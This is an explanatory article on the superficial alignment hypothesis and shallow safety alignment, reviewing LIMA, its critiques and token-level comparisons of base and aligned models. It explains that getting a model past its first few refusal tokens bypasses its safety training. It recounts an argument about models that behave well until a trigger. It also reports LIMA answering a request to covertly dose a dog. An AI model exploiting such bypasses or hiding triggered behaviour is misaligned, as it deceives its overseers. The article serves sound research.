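# The superficial alignment hypothesis and shallow safety alignment in language models

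## What post-training does, and the two claims about it

The superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that a language model (a program that predicts text) acquires nearly all its knowledge and skill in the first and longest phase of its training, on a very large body of text. The later training that turns it into a chat assistant such as ChatGPT mostly teaches it what an assistant's answers look like. A narrower claim, shallow safety alignment, is that training an assistant to refuse dangerous requests changes its behaviour mainly in the first few words of an answer. The two claims date from 2023 and 2024 respectively, and researchers still dispute how far they hold.

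### From base model to assistant

Development starts with pretraining, in which developers feed a neural network text, much of it from the web, and the network predicts what comes next at each point. After each error, training slightly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The result is a base model, which continues any text it is given, including a question.

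Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, reports an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. Given the prompt "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old", the base model GPT-3 may well respond with "Please explain climate change to a six-year old" and go on listing similar requests. This is quite a sensible guess about how a random web page continues. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, begins its reply with "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", as quoted in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022).

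A base model can have the right answer and still be of little use to someone who asks for it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models supply the fact, and only the text around it differs. This example is easy, and much of the later argument is about whether the same is true of harder abilities.

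Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. It usually starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. Human writers, or more often now other language models, produce example prompts with good responses, and the model trains on them with the same objective as in pretraining, predicting the next token. Often only errors on the response count toward the training loss, not errors on the prompt. Developers also put each conversation in a chat template, a fixed layout in which special markers open and close every turn, so the model learns to produce an answer after the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

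Preference tuning comes next and trains the model on comparisons between responses. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example responses and ranked alternative responses to the same prompt. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then made responses with high predicted scores more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses. Lambert stresses that in instruction tuning the model imitates one given response piece by piece,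 whereas preference tuning grades whole responses and also shows which kinds to avoid.

Many recent models go through a further stage, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known result or a coding task with tests.

The amount of post-training data varies widely. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for instruction tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open recipe from late 2024, used about a million examples, about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 checkable problems. Pretraining is still far larger. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in the development of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion words and word pieces. The 32-billion-parameter model needed about 47 days of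 base training and about 9 days of post-training.

Post-training's share of computation is growing. By Lambert's figures, the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, and he expects the share to keep growing. The phases have also become less distinct. Ettinger and colleagues gave their base model an intermediate phase, midtraining, with data that deliberately included instructions and worked-out reasoning. Such a base model has already seen a good deal of assistant-like text, so researchers who compare it with its post-trained version will attribute to pretraining some of what developers in 2022 taught in post-training.

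### One token at a time

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the context, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities are its next-token distribution. The software picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw, appends it to the context and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text of $T$ tokens is therefore a product:

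$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Everything to the right of the bar is context, including the model's own earlier tokens as well as the user's. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that the network's computation at each position can draw on all earlier positions but no later ones.

An early token thus affects everything after it. When a user asks for something dangerous, an answer that opens with "I cannot" will most likely continue with a reason or an apology, while one that opens with "Sure, here is" will most likely continue with what the user wanted. Even if training changed only the probabilities at the opening, the full answers would be entirely different.

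To find out where two models differ, researchers give both the same context and compare their next-token distributions. Usually one is a base model and the other is the same model after post-training as an assistant, which this literature calls the aligned model. (The word implies nothing about good values.) The crudest comparison is whether both models rank the same token first. A finer one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution $P$ lies from a distribution $Q$:

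$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Take a vocabulary of two tokens, "I" and "Sure". At the start of an answer to a dangerous request, the aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model 0.2 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the aligned model from the base model is

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.35 - 0.21 = 1.15.$$

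The two terms are rounded. If at a later position the aligned model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the base model gives each 0.5, the result is about 0.02. Identical distributions give zero. The measure is not symmetric, so swapping the two models in the first example gives a different result, 1.36. The result can also be above zero when both models favour the same token. For example, if the aligned model gives two tokens 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the result is 0.23.

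Developers also use KL divergence in training. In RLHF, they commonly subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the divergence between the current model and the model at the start of RLHF, to keep the model from changing too much as it is trained for higher reward. Some of the similarity between a model before and after preference tuning is therefore deliberate.

### The two claims

Zhou, Liu and colleagues named the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* (2023). They propose that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pretraining text includes many formats, such as forum threads, encyclopedia articles and lists of exam questions, and on this view post-training selects one of them, the helpful reply. A rather small set of examples should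 therefore be enough to tune a base model, a corollary they tested with a thousand examples. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) had made a similar argument a year earlier. Its argument is that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, given that this training took less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) uses the term "shallow safety alignment" for cases where safety training has changed the base model's next-token distribution mainly over the first few tokens of the answer, enough to produce a basic refusal. Further into a harmful answer, the aligned model and the base model predict much the same tokens given the same context. The practical worry is that anything that gets the model through those first few tokens without a refusal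 also bypasses its safety training.

The hypothesis concerns what post-training adds to a model, while shallow safety alignment concerns where in an answer one part of post-training acts. Qi and colleagues describe the two ideas as related, but neither implies the other. If developers tune a model to answer everything in rhyme, and it already learned to rhyme in pretraining, the hypothesis holds even though the tuning changes word probabilities throughout each answer. Conversely, a model might learn new mathematics from reinforcement learning, which would contradict the hypothesis, while its safety training affects only opening words such as "I cannot".

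The word "alignment" adds to the confusion because researchers use it differently. Ouyang and colleagues used it for training a model to act on the user's intentions and to be helpful, honest and harmless, so safety was included from the start as one of several requirements for a useful assistant. Zhou and colleagues also focused on the assistant, describing alignment as learning a style or format for interacting with users. In the work on shallow safety alignment, the word mainly means training models to refuse harmful requests. A result about alignment in the assistant sense does not necessarily apply to refusals. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) avoid the ambiguity by writing that models are "adapted" to a task.

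### Three senses of "superficial"

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also object that the hypothesis does not define "knowledge" or "capabilities", so its supporters offer seemingly unrelated arguments and its critics can read it in ways that suit them. The word "superficial" also has at least three meanings in this debate.

Calling alignment superficial can mean that a little training is enough to produce it. The evidence for this is how few examples, hours of compute or changed weights the training needs. Some fine-tuning methods train less than 1% as many weights as the model has. At the extreme, a researcher changes no weights and relies on a well-designed prompt.

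Calling alignment "superficial" or "shallow" can mean that it changes few output tokens. Researchers measure this by comparing the base and aligned models' top tokens at each position, or the KL divergence between their next-token distributions. Even a few changed tokens can matter, since one "not" can reverse an answer and the opening can determine the rest of the response.

It can also mean that the model learns nothing new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes elicitation, which makes behaviours within the model's reach more likely, from creation, which extends what it can reach. The training method alone does not determine which occurs. Good enough demonstrations may transmit behaviour that the model would never have produced on its own, and reinforcement learning under a tight constraint may only amplify behaviour the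 model could already produce. This sense is the hardest to test, because a base model that fails at a task under one prompt might succeed under another.

OpenAI's remark about InstructGPT relies on a weak inference, that a model given little training has learned nothing new. Training on a single sentence can teach a model a telephone number that appears nowhere in its pretraining text. Long training may only make the model reliably give a correct answer that it used to give rarely.

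Post-training can have a large effect even if it adds nothing new to the model. Laubrock compared the answers of six base models and their post-trained versions with the output of probes, simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's internal activity. For statements with and without negation, the probes could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers until they were post-trained. On another task, telling human-written from AI-written German texts, post-training made the answers worse on average. Laubrock considers the results largely consistent with the hypothesis with respect to how the models represent text internally. The German texts are not public, so others cannot repeat that part of the study.

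Lambert accepts much of the elicitation view but rejects the hypothesis. He compares the base model to the chassis of a racing car that a good team can make much faster over a season, and cites OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 after a new round of post-training. But he thinks "superficial" is the wrong word for training that can teach a base model to reason at length and score higher on hard tests. He thinks even the elicitation view will probably hold only for lighter post-training than frontier models now receive.

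## A thousand training examples: the LIMA experiment

Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, released the LIMA paper in May 2023 and published it the same year at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. LIMA, short for "less is more for alignment", is also the name of the model they trained. They define the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment only teaches it which format to use. The introduction has a weaker version, in which alignment "can be a simple process" of learning a style that exposes what the model already knows. One well-tuned model would be enough to establish the weaker version but not the full definition, which is about alignment in general.

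"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tests the corollary that a small set of examples can "sufficiently tune" a pretrained model, but it does not specify how good the model must be for the tuning to count as sufficient.

LIMA cites *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters* (Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) in support of the corollary. Omer Levy worked on both papers. In the earlier experiment, the researchers trained 7,680 versions of T5, an older and much smaller language model, each on between 32 and 2,048 examples of a single task. On yes-or-no questions about a given passage, a T5 with 800 million weights got 65% correct after training on 32 examples and 85% after training on 2,048. GPT-3, with over 200 times as many weights and a few dozen examples in its prompt, scored 77.5%. On trivia questions without a passage, T5 models of the same size scored 11 to 12% regardless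 of the number of examples, while GPT-3 scored 71%. Removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions also eliminated most of the benefit of extra examples.

Kirstain and colleagues suggest that a few hundred examples can teach a model a strategy that works across questions, such as eliminating unlikely options, whereas a fact learned from one question rarely helps with another. Their claim about facts fits the superficial alignment hypothesis well, but their claim about strategies fits it less well, because a strategy learned from examples is arguably something new.

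### The data and the training

LIMA's training set has exactly 1,000 examples, each a prompt with one response.

| Source | Examples | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology forums | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other forums | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts, mostly short fiction | 150 | 274 |
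| Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| The paper's own authors | 200 | 334 |

The thousand examples total about 750,000 tokens, nearly half of them from wikiHow. Zhou and colleagues chose examples with varied prompts, but with responses that all sounded like a helpful assistant. They took highly rated questions and the top answer to each from Stack Exchange, dropping answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. They picked the Reddit posts by hand because the most popular replies there tend to be jokes. In the answers they wrote themselves, they kept to one tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it. Thirteen of their own prompts were to some degree toxic or malicious, and for these they wrote partial or full refusals with an explanation.

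They then tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion weights, on these examples by ordinary supervised training, with no reinforcement learning or preference data. Over 15 passes through the data, the model got worse at predicting Stack Exchange text it had not seen, which is normally a sign of memorising the training examples. Yet ChatGPT gave its answers higher marks as training went on. Because they had no reliable automatic measure, the researchers read answers to 50 development prompts and chose a version by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes.

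LIMA received some human input beyond its thousand training examples. People judged which version of the model was best and adjusted the data after seeing the model fail. In early experiments, it often mishandled requests for a particular structure, such as a summary in bullet points, so the researchers added six examples with such requirements. Afterwards, the model could write a marketing plan for a coffee shop under five prescribed headings, although the training data contained no marketing plans.

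### How LIMA compared with other models

The test set had 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 written by a second group of the paper's authors. The first group had written 200 of the training prompts and the development prompts. This split was meant to keep the test independent of the training data, but according to a footnote, there was "significant contact between the groups" beforehand, and their shared assumptions show in the data. The test prompts may therefore resemble LIMA's training examples more than strangers' requests would.

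For each test prompt, crowd workers compared an answer from LIMA with one from a rival model and judged whether either was significantly better. The rivals were Alpaca 65B (the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples), OpenAI's DaVinci003 and GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, all as of April 2023. The paper's headline result is that LIMA's answer was "equivalent or strictly preferred" on 43% of prompts against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Bard and 65% against DaVinci003.

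These shares include ties. In a critique on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who work on AI safety, Nardo (2023), in *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, separated the ties and estimated how often raters would prefer LIMA if they always had to choose:

| Rival | LIMA better | Neither | Rival better | LIMA's estimated share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64% |
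| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 29% |

The estimates assume that raters' preferences follow a bell curve and that raters call a tie when their preference is weak. Leaving out the ties gives LIMA an even lower share against GPT-4, 24%. GPT-4 won clearly by either method. The 43% figure is also far from parity, because by the same count, which includes ties, GPT-4's answers were at least as good as LIMA's in 82% of cases. LIMA led DaVinci003 by 44% to 35%, but on 300 prompts chance could explain a lead that small.

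The comparison also can't isolate the effect of post-training, because GPT-4, Claude, Bard and DaVinci003 differ from LIMA in their pretraining too. A supporter of the hypothesis could say that GPT-4 won because of its better pretraining. Only Alpaca has the same base model, and LIMA beat it with 1,000 examples to Alpaca's 52,000. But OpenAI's DaVinci003 generated Alpaca's examples, while people carefully chose or wrote LIMA's. The result is good evidence that quality can outweigh quantity, but it doesn't show how LIMA would have done against a model trained on 52,000 examples as good as its own.

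Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge and found a similar pattern. GPT-4 chose LIMA's answer over its own in 19% of cases. Its judgments matched the crowd workers' 78% of the time, while the crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time. Both rates count half a point when only one of the two judges called a tie.

The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. Of these, 50% were excellent, another 38% met the requirements of the prompt, and 12% failed. The training set contained something of a related format for 43 of the 50 prompts, so the researchers added 13 prompts unlike anything in it, for a total of 20 unfamiliar ones. On these, 45% of LIMA's answers were excellent and 20% failed. That is slightly worse, but with 20 prompts the difference amounts to one or two answers.

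### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out why the small set worked, the researchers trained a smaller LLaMA with 7 billion weights, which they found more stable with at least 2,000 examples. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6. The model scored higher when trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers than on 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions. The researchers attributed the difference to the variety of the Stack Exchange prompts, but acknowledged that the two sites may differ in other ways. Without filtering, the Stack Exchange model scored half a point lower. Quantity seemed not to matter, since the grade stayed about the same when they increased the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold.

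This last result supports the hypothesis most directly, but it depends heavily on the grading scale. ChatGPT's grading instructions do not mention correctness. They reserve the top grade for answers that are easy to follow because they use headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and the description of the next grade down mentions poor organisation. A model that had learned to lay out its answers well would soon reach the top of this scale, and further gains in maths or programming might not raise its score. Critics discussed by Vergara-Browne and colleagues say that performance on many tasks levels off only after a good deal more fine-tuning.

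All of LIMA's 1,000 training examples consist of one prompt and one response, so none of them shows how to continue a conversation. In ten live test conversations, the model often referred back to earlier turns, but in six it failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then wrote ten dialogues, adapted 20 more from Stack Exchange comments, and trained the base model again on all 1,030 examples. The share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The retrained model was significantly better in seven of the ten conversations and tied in the other three.

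Thirty dialogues cannot contain much about the topics of the test conversations, so most of the knowledge the model needed to discuss them must have come from pretraining. Pretraining had probably exposed the model to the pattern of a conversation too, since forums and fiction are full of dialogue. However, the test included only ten conversations, and the people who built the model both held and graded them.

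The 13 refusals in LIMA's training data improved its safety less than the 30 dialogues improved its conversation. The test set included 30 sensitive prompts, and LIMA responded safely to 80% of them, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address. When a user wanted something that would "look natural" to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it suggested an antihistamine and explained how to give it. The researchers noticed that the model was more likely to respond unsafely when the malicious intent was implicit, as it was in this prompt.

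### From few examples to the hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues conclude that LIMA "strongly supports" the superficial alignment hypothesis, because a few examples should be enough if alignment only teaches a format, and a few were enough. But, as with OpenAI's argument about InstructGPT, a small amount of training may still have taught the model something new. Checking this requires knowing what the base model could already do, for instance with a good prompt, and the paper does not include the base LLaMA 65B among the five models it compares with LIMA.

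The first step also does not strictly follow, because a model might know everything it needs and still require many examples before it uses the right format every time. LIMA's refusals could be an example, since it was able to refuse but often did not. If a thousand examples had been too few, a defender of the hypothesis could have said that the model had the knowledge but needed more practice with the format. So training on a small dataset could neither prove the hypothesis by succeeding nor refute it by failing.

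LIMA does show that training a model people like to talk to takes much less instruction data than developers were using in 2023, when some datasets had millions of examples. Researchers have since tried the same approach on reasoning.

### The forum debate

Nardo would have liked the hypothesis to be true, because developers could then build a safe and competent question-answering system by pretraining on the whole internet and tuning on a curated set of safe answers. But in the June 2023 critique, Nardo calls the paper "straightforwardly misleading". Apart from the treatment of ties, Nardo's main complaint is that the paper reports no results on standard benchmarks, which would have shown whether LIMA can recall facts, avoid common falsehoods or write working code. Nardo also objects that RLHF exists largely to make harmful or deceptive answers rarer. A model that gives slightly better answers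 on average but abuses the user a tenth of the time would win LIMA's comparison and still be the worse product.

Nardo also criticizes the safety test because LIMA's developers wrote most of the prompts themselves, and people are poor judges of the safety of a system they cannot break. The developers could have sent the same 30 prompts to GPT-4, Claude and Bard within minutes. Without those results, there is nothing to compare the 80% with.

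Several readers thought the critique went too far. One considered human judgement generally better than benchmarks, which may be badly designed or may have leaked into the training data, and pointed out that GPT-4 was the best model available, so even losing to it respectably meant something. Another replied that MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and similar tests measure capabilities, which alignment training was unlikely to improve anyway. That is true, but the hypothesis also predicts it, so running such tests before and after tuning would have been a sensible check.

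The longest disagreement was about Nardo's claim that the hypothesis is probably false. A base model has learned to imitate many kinds of writers, including deceptive ones. A small set of good answers fits an honest helper and a deceiver who behaves well until some trigger equally well, so tuning on it cannot rule out the deceiver. Nardo thinks RLHF can in theory avoid this problem because it makes the model something other than a text predictor. A reader objected that the hypothesis never promised to eliminate bad answers. Nardo replied that the argument was against the corollary, and that if the corollary is false, so is the hypothesis. Nardo conceded that the paper leaves "sufficiently" undefined and that its authors might be content with a model that is safe 80% of the time. The exchange also appears on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum, under the heading *The Superficial Alignment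 Hypothesis is probably false*.

The concession matters more than Nardo allows. If 80% is sufficient, LIMA confirms the corollary, but if "sufficient" means safe against any request, LIMA's four failures out of ten refute it. The argument about deceivers also separates LIMA from RLHF less clearly than Nardo suggests, because RLHF raters also see only a finite number of answers and would not correct a model that behaved well in all of them. Nardo's point about the missing benchmarks is stronger, but the critique is wrong to count their absence against the corollary, since it is only a gap in the evidence.

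### Benchmarks and the look of a good answer

Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) filled part of this gap a few months later in *LIMIT*. They tuned two open base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on LIMA's examples and compared them with versions tuned on 56,000 to 59,000 examples that mostly had short, factual answers. The LIMA versions did better with GPT-4 as the judge but worse on 34 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

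Jha and colleagues also tuned models on random samples of 1,000 to 5,000 examples from the large sets. These models did about as well on the benchmarks as models tuned on the full sets, but GPT-4 rated their open-ended answers poorly. Mixing 1,000 of these examples with LIMA's 1,000 gave good results on both kinds of test. A small dataset was enough each time, as long as it resembled the test. This fits the idea that tuning mostly teaches a format, at least for short questions. Jha and colleagues left out the benchmarks' programming category, and their results have little bearing on tasks that require long solutions.

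The disagreement between GPT-4's judgements and the benchmarks raises the more basic question of whether people comparing two answers can tell if a model's answers are accurate. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, which appeared in the same month as LIMA. Developers were cheaply tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. The researchers built such imitations from GPT-2 and LLaMA models with between 1.5 and 13 billion weights. They trained them on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, around 200 times as much text as LIMA's training set.

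Seventy-one crowd workers then compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which answer was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Like LIMA's figures, this one includes ties. The prompts excluded programming, which crowd workers could not reliably check. On the benchmarks, however, the imitations were no better than their base models and sometimes worse, and adding more conversations did not help. GPT-4's ratings were similarly misleading, following the same trends as the crowd workers' but favoring ChatGPT slightly more.

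The researchers measured which features of ChatGPT's answers the models had learned. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the untuned LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the imitation with the most training data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used one 83% of the time. After only 20 million tokens, 99% of the imitation's answers had an authoritative tone, up from 57%. In one example, a user asks how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. ChatGPT and the imitation both give an overview and then list differences, but ChatGPT's points are mostly right and the imitation's are all wrong. A crowd worker without training in the subject would be unlikely to notice the errors.

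The test of factual knowledge used Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. LLaMA 13B scored 20 before tuning and 15 after tuning on the general conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31. Part of the drop may be due to format, since the scoring looks for an exact short answer and the conversations had taught the model to chat. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the conversational style conflicts with the benchmarks. They also trained the model on 6,000 short factual questions that ChatGPT had written and answered in the style of the test, and its score rose to 27. The experiment does not show how much of that gain came from new facts and how much from practice in giving short answers.

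They conclude that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mostly trains the model to extract knowledge it already has. This is very close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. But their results also weaken LIMA's main evidence for it, because raters gave high marks to models whose factual knowledge had not improved. LIMA could therefore have earned its good ratings despite large gaps in its knowledge, and a method that did add knowledge might have earned no higher ratings.

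The study may exaggerate ChatGPT's lead, because ChatGPT may have seen some of the benchmark questions in training. The researchers also used only supervised training, although they could have added reinforcement learning based on ChatGPT's judgements. The study's models, like LIMA and the models it was compared with, date from 2023 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones. None of the imitation models went through the long reinforcement learning on checkable problems that many recent models receive.

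## Comparing base and aligned models token by token

Ratings of finished answers, such as LIMA's, mix style with content and don't show what the base model could have written itself. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, published seven months after LIMA, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base models with their aligned versions at every token of an answer. They consider this direct evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis and LIMA's evidence indirect.

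### The base-rank method

The aligned model first answers a question by greedy decoding, which means that the software takes the most probable token every time. This produces one fixed answer, with tokens $o_1, \dots, o_T$. The researchers then go through the answer position by position. At position $t$, they give the base model the question $q$ and the first $t-1$ tokens of the aligned model's answer, and record the base model's next-token distribution. They sort the vocabulary by probability and look up the place of $o_t$, the token that the aligned model wrote there. This place is the token's base rank:

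$$\eta_t = 1 + \#\{x : P_{\text{base}}(x \mid q, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}) > P_{\text{base}}(o_t \mid q, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1})\}$$

A token's base rank is one plus the number of tokens to which the base model assigns a higher probability. Lin and colleagues call a position unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is greater than 3. The aligned model always outputs its most probable token, so the two models have the same most probable token at every unshifted position.

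Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the aligned model writes "Great question! The capital of Australia is Canberra." With punctuation marks as tokens, the answer has ten. The base model's choices and ranks in this table are invented:

| Position | Aligned model's token | Base model's first choice | Base rank | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Great | The | 60 | shifted |
| 2 | question | question | 1 | unshifted |
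| 3 | ! | . | 2 | marginal |
| 4 | The | The | 1 | unshifted |
| 5 | capital | capital | 1 | unshifted |
| 6 | of | of | 1 | unshifted |
| 7 | Australia | Australia | 1 | unshifted |
| 8 | is | is | 1 | unshifted |
| 9 | Canberra | Canberra | 1 | unshifted |
| 10 | . | . | 1 | unshifted |

Eight positions are unshifted, one is marginal and one is shifted. The base model would rarely have opened with "Great", but after that word, "question" is the most likely next token for both models.

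In the experiment, the two models receive different text. The base model gets the question under the heading "Query" and the answer so far under "Answer". The chat model gets its official template and, in the example Lin and colleagues show, a long instruction to be helpful, safe and honest. Some of the measured difference may therefore come from this instruction rather than from training, especially where the chat model adds a warning.

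### The results for three pairs of models

Lin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts, of which 800 were ordinary requests (300 of them from LIMA) and 200 were meant to elicit harmful answers. For Meta's Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. The unshifted and marginal tokens, 92.2% of the total, had a base rank of three or better.

The paper repeats the comparison with two more pairs, Llama-2-7B with Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B with Mistral-7B-Instruct. The main text gives the share of shifted tokens as 5 to 7% for all three pairs, but the conclusion gives 5 to 8%. The second range fits the 92.2% figure better, since that leaves 7.8%.

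The words at shifted positions were similar across the pairs and included "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To". Many of them open an answer politely ("Thank", "Hello", "Great") or introduce a list ("Here are some", "including"). Others belong to refusals and warnings, such as "sorry", "Instead" and the first part of "apologize". "Remember" often introduces a closing reminder. Lin and colleagues call most of these tokens stylistic. Words that carry knowledge were mostly at unshifted positions. In one answer, for example, the base model also ranked the key word, "Chihuahua", first.

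The two models also became more similar as the answer went on. Lin and colleagues averaged three measures over all prompts at each token position. KL divergence fell, the average base rank dropped below 5 soon after the fifth token, and the probability that the base model gave to the aligned model's token kept rising, coming close to 1 towards the end.

Late tokens are easier for any model to predict, so agreement between base and aligned models on those tokens does not by itself show that post-training acts mainly on the opening. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) estimates how many plausible next tokens a model has at each point, a number that usually falls as a text continues. When the researchers replaced the beginning of a model's text with random tokens, the number jumped, then fell again as the model continued from its own words. This happened with both base and aligned models.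 When both models put almost all their probability on one next token, they will usually agree on it, whatever post-training has changed.

The average also hides differences between prompts. A fifth of the prompts were meant to elicit harm, so refusals contribute to the large shift at the beginning. Later work on shallow safety alignment examined such requests separately. Answers also vary in length, so the average at a late position comes only from the longer ones. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025), which applies the base-rank method to reasoning models, warns that absolute positions can therefore mislead.

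### The base model continues someone else's answer

Lin and colleagues report that base and aligned models "behave the same in decoding on most positions". This is true of single tokens when the base model is given the aligned model's text up to that point. On its own, the base model might still write a largely different answer.

If every position had an independent 77.7% chance of a match, the chance of ten matches in a row would be

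$$0.777^{10} \approx 0.08,$$

or 8%. For a hundred tokens, it would be about one in 90 billion. Real positions are not independent. Mismatches are more common near the beginning, so long runs of matches are more likely later in an answer than this calculation suggests. But a base model that has to write the answer itself starts at the beginning, where it is most likely to choose something else. From its first different token on, it has a different context, and the 77.7% no longer applies.

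The same paper also compares responses that each model generated on its own, with GPT-4 and ChatGPT as judges. Prompted with the plain "Query" and "Answer" template, Llama-2-7B scored 3.05 out of 5 for helpfulness and 1.57 for safety. The chat version scored 4.10 and 5.00.

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly large difference between the newer Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version. Each model answered open-ended prompts from real users ten times. The base model's ten answers fell into an average of 8.13 groups with different meanings, compared with 2.58 for the aligned model. The average score from a reward model was 1.28 for the base model's answers and 7.62 for the aligned model's. Yet the paper also says the two models can write an answer together, taking turns word by word, because they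 agree on most tokens. Both findings hold because diversity and quality were measured over whole answers, while agreement concerns only the next token in a shared context.

Supporters of the hypothesis can accept all of this, because they expect a base model to produce the wrong format on its own. They can argue that the aligned model's opening steers it to the right one. Lin and colleagues give some direct evidence for this. The base model Llama-2-7B continued fluently from "Thank you for asking! The" to the answer about the Chihuahua. These words do not contain the fact or narrow it down, so it must have come from the base model. The researchers then replace the aligned model's opening with a fixed prompt.

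The argument is weaker for answers in which later tokens depend on earlier decisions. Suppose an aligned model solves a maths problem in six steps, starting with a useful substitution. A base model that receives this first step may rank nearly every token in the other five steps as most likely, since they follow by routine algebra. The method would then count most of the solution as unshifted, although the base model might never have found the substitution on its own. The same can happen whenever the aligned model's prefix contains the hard part of the answer, such as the first lines that make a program's structure clear or the opening paragraph that sets out an essay's argument.

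Many matches are also easy for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Llama-2 splits the name Siegel into "Sie" and "gel", and after "Jerry Sie" almost any model trained on text about Superman would rank "gel" first. Common phrases and grammatical endings are similarly easy to predict. The 77.7% therefore needs to be compared with the figure for another pair of models, such as two that everyone agrees have different knowledge, but Lin and colleagues do not make this comparison.

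### Shifted tokens that decide the content

Even a small share of shifted tokens can include the important ones. Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to the test prompts averaged 247 words, so at 7.8% a typical answer has at least 19 shifted positions. If one of them is "cannot", the answer is a refusal. If it is "However", the answer may explain why a medicine that is usually safe would be dangerous for this user. The base model may then predict every word of the explanation, but the shifted word makes the explanation necessary. Lin and colleagues' label "stylistic" therefore describes "Hello" much better than it describes "cannot".

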